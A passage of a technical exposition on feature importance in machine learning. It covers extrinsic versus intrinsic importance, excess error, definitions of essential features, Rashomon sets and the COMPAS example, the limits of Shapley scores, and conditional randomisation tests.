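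Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, have a name for each of these claims. *Extrinsic importance* describes what a feature contributes to a fitted prediction rule. *Intrinsic importance* describes how much predictive information it carries in the population. We write $R(f)$ for the expected loss of a rule $f$ on a new case, $f_0$ for the best possible rule that uses all the features, and $f_{0,-j}$ for the best possible rule without feature $j$. As before, hats mark the rules that a learning procedure actually produces. Then

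$$\text{Extrinsic}_j = R(\hat f_{-j}) - R(\hat f), \qquad \text{Intrinsic}_j = R(f_{0,-j}) - R(f_0).$$

Extrinsic importance, in this form, is the drop-and-refit score. It depends on the training rows, the learning procedure and its settings, and it is negative when a feature does harm. Intrinsic importance depends only on the population and the loss. It cannot be negative, since the best rule is free to ignore a feature, and for a noise feature it is zero. (Zhao and Williamson take the training data as given, whereas the hypothesis of the tree-swapping test averages over possible training sets. Both are extrinsic.)

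Cheng and Zheng (2026), in *LOCO-AdaMP*, make the same distinction between "population" and "machine learning" importance. They study machine learning importance because anyone deploying or debugging a particular model needs to know what contributes to that model's accuracy.

Even intrinsic importance depends on how success is measured. Williamson and colleagues allow several measures, including squared error and classification accuracy, and a feature can matter under one measure but not another. Suppose half the population carries a gene variant, and the risk of a disease is 40% for carriers and 10% for everyone else. The best yes-or-no prediction is "no" for everyone, even if we know who the carriers are. It is right 75% of the time, so the variant has zero intrinsic importance for accuracy. If we instead predict the probability of disease and measure squared error, knowing who carries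 the variant lowers the expected loss from 0.1875 to 0.165, so its importance is 0.0225.

A noise feature always has zero intrinsic importance, but under squared error an informative feature can too, because the best prediction is the average outcome given the features. If two bus lines have the same average delay but one is erratic, knowing the line tells a passenger something about the delay without changing the best single guess.

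### The excess-error identity

How far apart can the two kinds of importance be? Subtracting one definition from the other and regrouping the terms gives

$$\text{Extrinsic}_j - \text{Intrinsic}_j = \bigl[R(\hat f_{-j}) - R(f_{0,-j})\bigr] - \bigl[R(\hat f) - R(f_0)\bigr].$$

Each bracket is an *excess error*, which is how much worse a fitted rule does than the best possible rule with the same features. So extrinsic importance exceeds intrinsic importance by the reduced model's excess error minus the full model's.

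For squared error, Zhao and Williamson give each bracket an exact form. The outcome is $Y = f_0(X) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the features are. For a new case,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \hat f(X))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\varepsilon\,(f_0(X) - \hat f(X))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_0(X) - \hat f(X))^2\bigr].$$

The middle term is zero, because the new case played no part in training. The first term is $R(f_0)$. The excess error is therefore the last term, the average squared distance between the fitted rule and the best one. The same steps work for the reduced model, and

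$$\text{Extrinsic}_j - \text{Intrinsic}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f_{-j} - f_{0,-j})^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f - f_0)^2\bigr].$$

The one-feature shrinkage example shows how large the gap between intrinsic and extrinsic importance can be. The coefficient's expected squared error was 1.00 under least squares and 0.20 after the best amount of shrinkage. Adding enough small noise columns can produce this shrinkage. If a new input has mean zero and variance 1, these figures are also the excess errors of the predictions. The block of noise columns has an intrinsic importance of 0 and an extrinsic importance of 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80. With the error variance of 4, adding the columns lowers the total expected error from 5.00 to 4.20.

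The figure of 0.80 reflects the reduced model more than the columns. If the true coefficient is 2 instead of 0.5, the same columns have an extrinsic importance of 1.00 − 2.60 = −1.60. If the coefficient is 0.5 but both models already use the best ridge penalty, the columns only add unneeded shrinkage, and their extrinsic importance is about −0.01. Their intrinsic importance is zero in all three cases.

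The gap can also make a real feature look less important than it is. One of Zhao and Williamson's simulations had 1,000 rows and 60 independent features, two of which influenced a yes-or-no outcome. Each of the two had an intrinsic importance of 0.071. The extrinsic importance was also 0.071 with logistic regression, which matched the way they had generated the data, but 0.057 with linear regression. Williamson and colleagues' method for estimating intrinsic importance, used with a random forest, gave an average estimate of 0.059, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 57.5% of 200 repetitions. By the identity, the forest with the feature must have fallen further short of its ideal than the forest without it, which is plausible because it had more to learn.

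The score can be right even if both models are poor, because extrinsic and intrinsic importance are equal whenever the two models have the same excess error, however large. For noise features, a replacement test with the right substitutes makes the excess errors equal on average, because it gives both models the same kind of table.

### Fast enough convergence

Williamson and colleagues want tests and confidence intervals for intrinsic importance. They recommend estimating both best rules with flexible, well-tuned learners and measuring the difference in performance on held-out data. The excess errors must then become negligible. To ensure this, their theory requires the distance between each fitted rule and its ideal to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of rows $n$ grows. For squared error, this distance is the square root of the excess error.

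The exponent comes from comparing the excess error with the sampling variation. The measured difference varies from sample to sample by an amount that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, and the excess error is the square of the distance. If the distance shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the excess error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and eventually becomes negligible compared with the sampling variation.

Suppose the sample grows from a thousand rows to a million, so that the sampling variation falls by a factor of 32. If the distance shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, the excess error falls by a factor of 100 and becomes smaller relative to the sampling variation. If the distance shrinks like $n^{-1/6}$, the excess error falls only by a factor of 10, so it triples relative to the sampling variation. In that case both models have improved, but a drop test is more likely to be misleading about a noise feature,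 unless the two excess errors happen to cancel.

Williamson and colleagues also address a problem that arises only when the true importance is zero. The full and reduced models then estimate the same rule, so their errors on the same cases are nearly identical. The difference between the errors and the standard error of that difference both shrink toward zero, and the usual normal approximation fails. To avoid this, they measure the two models on separate parts of the data, as in the split-sample test above. They also suggest testing whether the importance exceeds some threshold $\beta$, because a tiny importance may be of no scientific interest. A high threshold would also give some protection against excess error, but choosing it for that purpose would require knowing how large the excess errors are.

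Mentch and Zhou accept the definition of intrinsic importance but doubt that tests can establish it in practice. They show that for squared error, the test of intrinsic importance uses the same variance estimate as their split-sample test of extrinsic importance. An analyst can carry out nearly the same steps and describe the result as either kind of importance. A rejection is evidence that the features carry information of their own if the convergence condition holds; otherwise it shows only that they helped this kind of model. Because the best possible rules are unknown, the analyst cannot tell directly from the data whether the condition holds.

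Both sides recommend tuning, but Mentch and Zhou don't think it guarantees fast convergence. As a warning, they cite simulations by Hastie and colleagues of best subset selection, which fits every possible linear model. At low signal-to-noise ratios, the method predicted poorly even after tuning on a large validation set.

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, are also sceptical. They cite convergence rates typically slower than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of features, for neural networks with far more parameters than they need, and similar behaviour for forests. With 20 features that rate is $n^{-1/22}$, which at a million rows is 0.53, compared with 0.03 for $n^{-1/4}$. Learning may be faster when the outcome depends on some simpler structure behind the features, but they think these models are unlikely to meet the condition even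 then. A logistic regression with a fixed number of features meets it easily, since its distance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, but only if one knows the right form for the regression.

The doubt seems justified for flexible learners, but Mentch and Zhou's simulations can't settle how much harm it does, because they used untuned, full-depth trees, which is not what Williamson and colleagues advise. Another simulation, by Zhao and Williamson, had more favourable results. It used 2,000 rows and 800 features in 14 overlapping groups, 11 of which contained only noise. With a lasso-penalised logistic regression, the 95% intervals for the intrinsic importance of these 11 groups were entirely above zero in at most 1.6% of 500 repetitions, below the 2.5% expected from a two-sided interval. The intervals for the three groups with real signal were entirely above zero every time. But the model had the right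 form and the signal was strong, so the result is weak evidence about very noisy data, where noise columns help most.

### Reducing the excess error

Better models should help if excess error is the problem. Paillard and colleagues compare two ways of using several models to score a feature: averaging the models' drop-and-refit scores, or averaging their predictions and scoring the combined model. Averaging the scores makes the result more stable but leaves the typical excess error unchanged. Averaging the predictions reduces the excess error, because the average of several differing predictions has a lower squared error than those predictions have on average.

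They derive that, apart from sampling variation, scoring the combined model multiplies the error of the importance estimate by about $\rho + (1-\rho)/B$, the same factor by which averaging shrinks the variance of $B$ predictions with pairwise correlation $\rho$. For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. The derivation assumes that the squared biases of the full and reduced models cancel. They would not cancel in the shrinkage example, where the squared bias is 0 without the noise columns and 0.16 with them.

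Their experiments support the advice for ordinary features. On three artificial problems with 20 features, 512 rows and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, scoring the combined neural network estimated importance more accurately than averaging the separate scores, and better separated relevant from irrelevant features. They then predicted the body mass index of 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, from proteins in their blood. An ensemble of ten boosted-tree models explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the average single model. Scoring the ensemble showed more clearly that two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass were important. When the individual models' scores were averaged instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

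For noise features, this is only a partial remedy. Mentch and Zhou's drop tests already followed the advice by scoring ensembles of 100 trees rather than individual trees, and noise columns still passed. Averaging removes the part of the variance that comes from disagreement among the trees, but the noise columns still reduced the error that remained.

Another approach uses a single trained model of the outcome, so it does not need the errors of two independently trained models to match, as drop-and-refit does. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) study a method that predicts the feature from the other features, shuffles the residuals, and adds them back to the predictions to make a substitute column. The method then runs the original model with that column in place of the feature. They prove that, in large samples, a noise feature's score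 tends to zero if either the substitute column comes close to the right distribution or the model learns to ignore the feature. Bagged full-depth trees do not ignore noise columns in noisy data, so for them the method would have to rely on good substitutes.

Cheng and Zheng also estimate extrinsic importance, but for a better model. They build ensembles from many small random subsets of rows and columns. To score a feature, they average only the models trained without it, which saves retraining. In later rounds they sample promising features more often, and this improved predictions substantially in simulations with 200 rows and 50 or 500 features. They prove that, under mild conditions, their confidence intervals for extrinsic importance are accurate in large samples. An interval entirely above zero is evidence about the ensemble. It is evidence about the population only if the full and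 reduced ensembles fall about equally short of their ideals, as the excess-error identity shows.

On real data, the two kinds of importance can mostly agree but differ in detail. Zhao and Williamson applied one method of each kind to data on 611 laboratory-made HIV viruses, using about 800 features of a viral protein to predict whether an antibody neutralises the virus. Both methods put the same three groups of features near the top, including the sites where the antibody binds. The extrinsic method also gave a fairly large score to a group of sites where sugar molecules can attach to the protein. Zhao and Williamson are cautious about that score because the sample is small for so many features and the groups overlap. The sites may carry information that the other groups lack, or they may only have been useful to the fitted ensemble.

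## What it could mean for a feature to be essential

A biologist might argue that doctors should measure a certain blood protein, or an engineer that a new sensor would improve a forecast. Showing that the new measurement lowers a model's error is weak support for either claim, because adding columns of random numbers can lower the error too. Mentch and Zhou think the question in such cases is how "essential" the feature is, meaning whether it improves the model by clearly more than randomised alternatives would. They don't define the term formally, but refer readers to a related discussion in Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), where the central idea is rather different. There are at least four reasonable definitions, and they give different answers even on very simple examples.

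### Essential by replacement

The first definition takes Mentch and Zhou's wording literally. Let $R$ be the expected error of a model trained with the feature, $R_{\text{drop}}$ the error of one trained without it, and $R_{\text{sub}}$ the error of one trained with a random substitute in its place. The feature's improvement minus the substitute's improvement is

$$(R_{\text{drop}} - R) - (R_{\text{drop}} - R_{\text{sub}}) = R_{\text{sub}} - R,$$

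which is the replace-and-refit score. A feature is *essential by replacement* if this score is positive.

Mentch and Zhou ask for an improvement that is "meaningfully or significantly" larger. The two criteria differ because, with enough test data, even a difference too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant.

Whether a feature counts as essential also depends on the learning procedure and on what replaces the feature's values. A procedure that cannot learn how an informative feature relates to the outcome will give that feature a score of about zero. The right replacement is a random draw from the feature's distribution given the other features. Shuffling the feature's values instead changes the result for some features.

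### Essential by information

Under the second definition, which does not involve the learning procedure, a feature is *essential by information* if it and the outcome are conditionally dependent given the other features, that is, if it is not a noise feature. For features with finitely many values, this is what Kohavi and John called *strong relevance* in 1997. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) restates their definitions as formulas. A feature is *weakly relevant* if it is not strongly relevant but adding it to some smaller set $S$ of the other features changes the probabilities of the outcome, so that $P(Y \mid X_j, S) \neq P(Y \mid S)$. A feature that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is irrelevant.

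*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) recounts the example with five binary features that led Kohavi and John to use two degrees of relevance. The outcome is 1 when exactly one of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 1 (an *exclusive-or*), and $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$. Only $X_1$ is strongly relevant, because knowing either $X_2$ or $X_4$ is enough to work out the other. But $X_1$ alone predicts the outcome no better than a coin toss, so keeping only the strongly relevant feature would not work. In *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, Turney therefore advises keeping all strongly relevant features, discarding all irrelevant ones, and discarding only some of the weakly relevant ones.

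A diagram with arrows from causes to effects also shows which features are strongly relevant, provided the data contain no independences beyond those the arrows imply. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) identifies these features as the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Those other causes are relevant because, for example, a fever is weaker evidence of flu in someone who has another infection. So a symptom can be essential for predicting a disease even when an indirect cause of the disease is not.

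### Essential to a class of models

Fisher and colleagues start from the fact that many models often predict about equally well, and one may rely heavily on a feature that another ignores. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. If importance varies this much among good models, it makes sense to study all of them.

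To do this, one first chooses a class of models $\mathcal F$, such as all linear models, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ from that class, and a tolerance $\epsilon$. With $e(f)$ for the expected loss of a model, the set of near-optimal models, or *Rashomon set*, is

$$\mathcal R(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal F : e(f) \le e(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}.$$

The next step is to measure how much each of these models relies on the feature. The measure is permutation importance, written as a ratio instead of a difference. With $e_{\text{switch}}(f)$ for the expected loss after shuffling $X_j$, the model's *reliance* on the feature is

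$$\text{MR}_j(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e(f)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature does not change the model's error, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles it. *Model class reliance* is the range of this ratio over the near-optimal set. If the upper end is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and one can discard it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, the feature is *essential to the class*, because every good model in the class relies on it, whichever algorithm finds the model.

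If the class contains every rule made by fixing the feature at a constant in one of its models, the lower end exceeds 1 exactly when doing without the feature raises the lowest achievable loss by more than $\epsilon$. To see why, suppose some near-optimal model $f$ has a ratio of 1 or less. Its loss after shuffling is an average over values of $X_j$ drawn independently of everything else, so some fixed value $a$ gives a loss no higher than that average. The rule $f(a, x_{-j})$, which always uses $a$ in place of the feature, is then also near-optimal, and it ignores the feature. Conversely, any rule that ignores the feature has a ratio of exactly 1, so if such a rule is near-optimal, the lower end is at most 1. Whether a feature counts as essential therefore depends largely on the choice of $\epsilon$, and with a large enough $\epsilon$ no feature does.

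Finding the range seems to require checking infinitely many models, but Fisher and colleagues can bound it with ordinary model fitting. For any $\gamma \ge 0$, let $h$ be the smallest value of $\gamma e(f) + e_{\text{switch}}(f)$ in the whole class. Every model then has $e_{\text{switch}}(f) \ge h - \gamma e(f)$. Dividing by $e(f)$, which for a near-optimal model is at most $c = e(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon$, gives

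$$\text{MR}_j(f) \ge \frac{h}{c} - \gamma.$$

They then search for the $\gamma$ that gives the best bound. This works for linear models and some flexible extensions of them, but they leave neural networks as an open problem.

### The recidivism example

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they built models to predict the tool's violence score from the public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a reference model on 500 defendants, set the tolerance at 10% of its cross-validated error, and used the other 2,873 defendants to measure reliance. They put race and sex in one group of features, and age, number of priors and whether the charge was a felony in another.

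| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Error after drop-and-refit, relative to before | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Range over near-optimal models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% interval for that range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Race and sex are not essential to this class of models. Dropping them lowered the error by 6%. The other three features are essential as a group, but the figures don't show whether any one of them is essential on its own.

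Conclusions about COMPAS itself require the further assumption that the class contains a good model that relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does, directly or through features missing from the data. If that holds, COMPAS's reliance on race and sex is probably no more than a factor of 1.73. That would not settle whether the tool is fair because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, prior convictions can stand in for race if the police arrest some groups of people disproportionately.

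### Listing the good models, and testing the ranges

Decision trees are harder to handle because no smooth formula describes the whole class. With ten yes-or-no features and a depth of at most four, there are more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ possible trees. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, found a way to list every near-optimal one. They score each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each final group. If the finished branches of a partly built tree already exceed the allowed total, every completion will too, so the algorithm discards them all. The list can still be enormous, with $10^{12}$ trees for the COMPAS data under one choice of penalty and a tolerance of 15%.

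An exact list of near-optimal models shows which models are good on a given table, but another sample of rows might have produced a different list. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 samples with replacement from an artificial table of 124 rows. The number of near-optimal models varied from ten to over ten thousand. On a scale where 0 means no importance, one sample gave a range of −0.1 to 0.33 for one feature, which suggests that a good model need not rely on it. Another sample gave 0.33 to 0.36, which would make the same feature essential to every good model.

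To get a more stable answer, Donnelly and colleagues compute, for each sample, the share of good models in which the feature's importance is at most $k$, and then average these shares over the samples. Repeating this for every $k$ gives a distribution of importance. This distribution is more informative than an unstable range, but it describes typical good models, whereas an essential feature is one that every good model uses. A feature could matter in 99% of the good models and still be dispensable, because the other 1% do without it.

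The choice of model class can also mislead. Fisher and colleagues simulated outcomes with a curved relationship to two features and used linear models to estimate how much the true relationship relied on each. Their intervals were reliable up to moderate curvature, but two to four times as wide as standard ones, and they failed when the curvature was stronger. Larger samples generally made these failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

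### Essential to one decision

The fourth definition concerns a single output of a single trained model, whether or not that output is correct. It comes from a branch of research that explains classifiers with formal logic. Let $\kappa$ be the classifier and $v$ the case. A set $S$ of features is *sufficient* if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the output:

$$\text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for every } i \in S, \text{ then } \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

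A sufficient set is minimal if removing any of its features would break the guarantee. One decision can have several minimal sufficient sets. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes features that occur in some of these sets from features that occur in all of them. Features that occur in all of them are *necessary*, or *essential to the decision*.

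In principle, one can easily check whether a feature is essential in this sense by varying it while holding all the other features fixed. If the output can change, the others are not sufficient, so every sufficient set must include the feature. Otherwise, the others are sufficient, and some minimal sufficient set excludes it.

The running example in Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) is a decision tree with four binary inputs. It outputs 1 if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0. Changing the second, third or fourth input alone turns the output into 1, so all three are necessary, while changing the first alone has no effect. The last three inputs form the only minimal sufficient set.

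*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes a graded version, the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature. In this example, the share is 0 for the first input and 1 for each of the others.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the four definitions to five cases. The replacement column assumes a substitute drawn from the right distribution, and the column for classes of models assumes a small tolerance.

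| Feature | By replacement | By information | To a class of models | To one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two exact copies | No | No | No | Depends on the rule |
| One input of an exclusive-or | Yes, if the procedure can learn the pattern | Yes | Yes, if the class can express the pattern | Yes |
| The square of another feature, offered to linear models | No, but yes with a shuffled substitute | No | Yes | Depends on whether it can vary alone |
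| A cause that acts through a measured mediator | No | No | No | Depends on the rule |
| A noise column that regularises bagging | No | No | No | Possible |

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be identical, with variance 1, and let the outcome be their common value plus noise of variance 1. Given $X_2$, the only possible replacement value for $X_1$ is the value it already has, so replacing it changes nothing. All linear rules $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ predict equally well. A rule's reliance on $X_1$ is $1 + 2w_1^2$, which is 1 if the rule uses only $X_2$, 3 if it uses only $X_1$, and 51 if the weights are 5 and −4. The range starts at 1 and has no upper limit unless the class restricts the weights.

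Whether a feature is necessary for a single decision depends on how the rule is written. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are binary copies of each other, and compare four rules that output 1 when $X_1$ is 1, when $X_2$ is 1, when both are 1, and when at least one is 1. All four rules give the same output in every case that can occur. But when both copies are 1, $X_1$ is necessary under the first and third rules and unnecessary under the other two. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the same point with a rule that averages two copies.

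The disagreement comes from inputs in which the copies differ, and such inputs never occur. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations, and proposes definitions that respect the constraints. If the copies must agree, fixing either one fixes both, so neither is necessary under any of the four rules.

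**Exclusive-or.** In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, the outcome is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, which work like the two switches of the staircase lamp. Suppose we also flip 10% of the outcomes at random. The best rule with both bits has a squared error of 0.09. With only one bit, the best rule predicts 0.5 every time and has an error of 0.25. Any tolerance below 0.16 therefore makes each bit essential to a class that contains the best rule with both bits. Linear models cannot express the pattern, so both bits are useless to them, and a replacement test with linear regression would find almost no effect from either bit.

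Raskutti and colleagues separate information from predictive value with an example in which $X_1$ is uniform between −1 and 1, $X_2 = X_1^2$, and the outcome equals $X_2$. Because $X_2$ can be calculated from $X_1$, it adds no information. But a straight line in $X_1$ cannot fit a parabola, so removing $X_2$ reduces the best linear model to a constant and raises its squared error from 0 to about 0.09. Every good linear model therefore needs $X_2$, but a model class that could square $X_1$ would not need it as a separate feature.

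Whether a replacement test shows $X_2$ to be essential depends on what replaces it. $X_1$ determines $X_2$, so a substitute drawn from the distribution of $X_2$ given $X_1$ is identical to the original column, and the score is zero. A shuffled column is useless to the linear model, so the score is as large as if $X_2$ had been dropped. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of reliance, which swaps a feature's values only between cases that match on the other features. Cases that match on $X_1$ also match on $X_2$, so this version would find no reliance here. Someone deciding what to measure can therefore ignore $X_2$, but someone who has to use a linear model still needs it as an input.

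**A mediated cause.** Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, high blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke, and the drug affects that risk in no other way. Once the table includes blood pressure, the treatment column is a noise feature, so it fails the three definitions that concern accuracy, even though giving the drug prevents strokes. Raskutti and colleagues have an example with the same structure, but their mediator is also an exact copy of the cause. In the drug example, blood pressure also varies for reasons other than the drug, so the two columns are not copies.

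None of the four definitions is about causes. If researchers assign the drug at random, they can test for a causal effect more simply, by checking whether the drug is associated with the outcome, ignoring all other features. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, a randomly assigned treatment has an effect exactly when this association exists.

Mentch and Zhou introduced the word "essential" for the case of a noise column that regularises bagging. A fresh random column regularises just as well as the original, so the original is not essential by replacement. If the column is independent of everything else, swapping its values between cases leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Every trained rule then has a reliance of exactly 1, even an ensemble whose trees split on the column many times. The column improves accuracy by changing which rule the training produces,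 and model class reliance doesn't measure this effect because it compares rules after training.

The column may still be essential to a particular decision. If the trees split on it and a case lies near the cut-off between two outputs, a different random number could change the output. The trained model then relies on the number for that decision, even though the number has nothing to do with the outcome.

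### Essential groups

Two copies are essential as a pair, although neither is essential by itself. In the example with the noisy outcome, replacing both with a random substitute raises the best achievable squared error from 1 to 2, because nothing else in the table contains their information. If we scramble the copies together, every best linear rule has a reliance of 3 on the pair, and with a tolerance of 0.1, the reliance of near-optimal linear rules ranges from 2.24 to 3.39.

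The definition for single decisions extends to groups of features. A group is essential if every minimal sufficient set contains at least one of its members or, equivalently, if changing the group's values can change the output. Marques-Silva and Huang call a smallest group of this kind a *contrastive explanation*. Under the rule that outputs 1 when at least one copy is 1, the pair is essential when both copies are 1, although neither copy is essential on its own.

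A group of features has unique information if any of its members does, so large groups easily have this property. The interesting groups are those that would lose it if any member were removed. Kohavi and John's example has two such groups, $X_1$ alone and $X_2$ with its opposite, $X_4$. Listing these groups describes the data better than listing single essential features, which would include only $X_1$.

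Twenty features form more than a million groups, so analysts usually have to choose in advance which groups to test. When the question is whether a new instrument is worth buying, the natural group is all the features it measures. Whether a feature or group is essential also depends on which other features are in the table. A feature's information is no longer unique once someone adds a copy of that feature, even though its relationship to the outcome has not changed.

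### Why Shapley scores do not identify essential features

Shapley scores, which come from game theory, are a popular way to divide credit among features. Let $V(S)$ be the value of having the features in $S$, for example the variance that the best model using them can explain. A feature's score is the average of what it adds to every subset of the others:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{1}{p\binom{p-1}{|S|}}\bigl[V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S)\bigr].$$

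The weights come from adding the features in random order. The scores sum to the total value of all the features, which is a large part of their appeal.

Raskutti and colleagues use the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, in which each link adds independent noise, to show the problem. If $X_1$ and all the noise terms have variance 1, then $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ on their own explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the variance of $Y$. Together they explain only 3, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing once $X_3$ is available.

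| Feature | Variance explained alone | Added when the other two are present | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| $X_3$ | 3 | 1 | 1.83 |

$X_1$ contributes 1 when it is added first, which happens a third of the time, and 0 in every other position. Its score is therefore positive, although $X_1$ is a noise feature in the full table. When $V$ measures what the best models can explain, as it does here, no contribution can be negative, so a positive score means only that the feature helps *some* subset and is therefore relevant, whether weakly or strongly.

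Features can have equal scores even when only some of them are essential. Suppose a binary outcome has variance 0.25. If two features are both copies of the outcome, the first one added explains 0.25 and the second explains nothing. If the outcome is instead the exclusive-or of two fair bits, the first bit added explains nothing and the second explains 0.25. All four features score 0.125, the average over the two orders, but only the bits are essential.

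Shapley scores for single decisions have a similar problem. In the four-input example, where $V(S)$ is the average output with the features in $S$ fixed at the case's values, the first input has a score of 0.17 and the three necessary inputs have −0.12 each. So the input with the largest absolute score is the one the decision does not need. Fixing it at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, which raises its score even though it makes no difference once the other inputs are known.

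Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs. In 62% of the functions, there was at least one case in which an input outside every minimal sufficient set had a higher absolute score than an input inside one. They conclude that Shapley scores are fundamentally flawed as explanations. That seems too strong, because only about 10% of all individual cases had this problem, and an input in no minimal set had the highest score in just 0.16%. Arbitrary functions of four bits are also not much like trained models. The examples do show that a high score is no evidence of necessity, but a score that averages over all subsets measures something else, which someone might reasonably want to know.

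MinShap is meant to bring the scores closer to essentiality by using a feature's *smallest* contribution to any subset instead of its average. In the chain, it gives the correct scores of 0, 0 and 1. Raskutti and colleagues explain that it works if a feature that adds nothing to one set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. Exclusive-or violates this condition. Each bit adds nothing on its own, so MinShap gives both a score of zero, although neither can predict the outcome without the other.

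## Which randomised alternative to compare with

The result of a replacement test depends on which random column replaces the feature. In Mentch and Zhou's simulations, noise columns passed the test about 5% of the time when the substitutes came from the right distribution, and far more often when they came from the wrong one. Both kinds of substitute were random and generated without using the outcome, so these two properties don't guarantee a fair comparison.

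### Four substitutes and the hypotheses they test

A comparison between a real column and a substitute tests whatever hypothesis would make the two interchangeable. The hypothesis is different for different substitutes.

| Substitute | How to make it | Hypothesis that the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Draw new numbers from a convenient distribution, such as the standard normal | The feature is noise of exactly this kind, unrelated to the outcome and the other features |
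| Shuffled copy | Put the feature's own values in random order | The feature, whatever its distribution, is unrelated to the outcome and the other features taken together |
| Conditional draw | For each row, draw a value from the feature's distribution given that row's other features | The feature is conditionally independent of the outcome |
| Knockoff | Make synthetic copies of all the features, such that swapping any original with its copy leaves the features' joint distribution unchanged | Conditional independence again, for many features at once |

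The neighbour's umbrella shows why the first two hypotheses are usually the wrong ones. Suppose the forecast is bad on half of all days, and it rains on 80% of those days and 10% of the others. The neighbour carries an umbrella on 90% of the bad-forecast days and 10% of the others. The neighbour considers only the forecast, so the umbrella is a noise feature. Still, it rains on 73% of the days with an umbrella and 17% of the days without one. If we shuffle the umbrella column, both figures become 45% on average. The shuffled column differs from the real one because it has lost its connection with the forecast, so the difference doesn't show whether the umbrella adds any information to the forecast.

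*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple fix for cases like this one. We shuffle the umbrella column separately within the bad-forecast days and the other days. The figures then stay at 73% and 17% on average, so the shuffled column is a fair substitute.

The choice of substitute matters because noise columns affect the predictions of real learners, and some raise or lower the error more than others. A perfect learner that had the forecast would use neither the umbrella nor either kind of shuffled copy, so the choice would not affect its error.

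### The argument for a conditional draw

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, turned the conditional draw into a general procedure, the *conditional randomisation test*. The case for it has four premises:

1. Given the other features, the substitute has the same distribution as the real feature.
2. The person who draws the substitute does not use the outcome.
3. The first two premises hold in the training rows and the test rows alike.
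4. The learner follows the same steps, including any tuning, whichever column is in the table.

Now suppose that the feature is conditionally independent of the outcome. Then

$$(\tilde X_j \mid X_{-j}, Y) \;\overset{d}{=}\; (\tilde X_j \mid X_{-j}) \;\overset{d}{=}\; (X_j \mid X_{-j}) \;\overset{d}{=}\; (X_j \mid X_{-j}, Y),$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". The first equality is premise 2, the second is premise 1, and the third is conditional independence. So the real column and the substitute relate to the rest of the table in the same way. By premise 3, this is true of the whole dataset, and by premise 4, the learner's error has the same distribution with either column.

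The learner may overfit badly or benefit from noise, but on average it does so equally with both columns. If the real column helps more than chance can explain, either a premise is false or the feature is not conditionally independent of the outcome. When we have good reason to trust the premises, such a gain is evidence that the feature contains information the others lack. The argument requires no assumptions about how the outcome depends on the features, and it holds for small samples and poor models.

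With several substitutes, all drawn independently, an even stronger statement holds. Under conditional independence, the real column and its substitutes are *exchangeable*, which means that rearranging them does not change their joint distribution. The real column is then equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between when we rank the columns by how well the model predicts with them. For $K$ substitutes, the p-value is

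$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{substitutes that do at least as well as the original}\}}{K + 1}.$$

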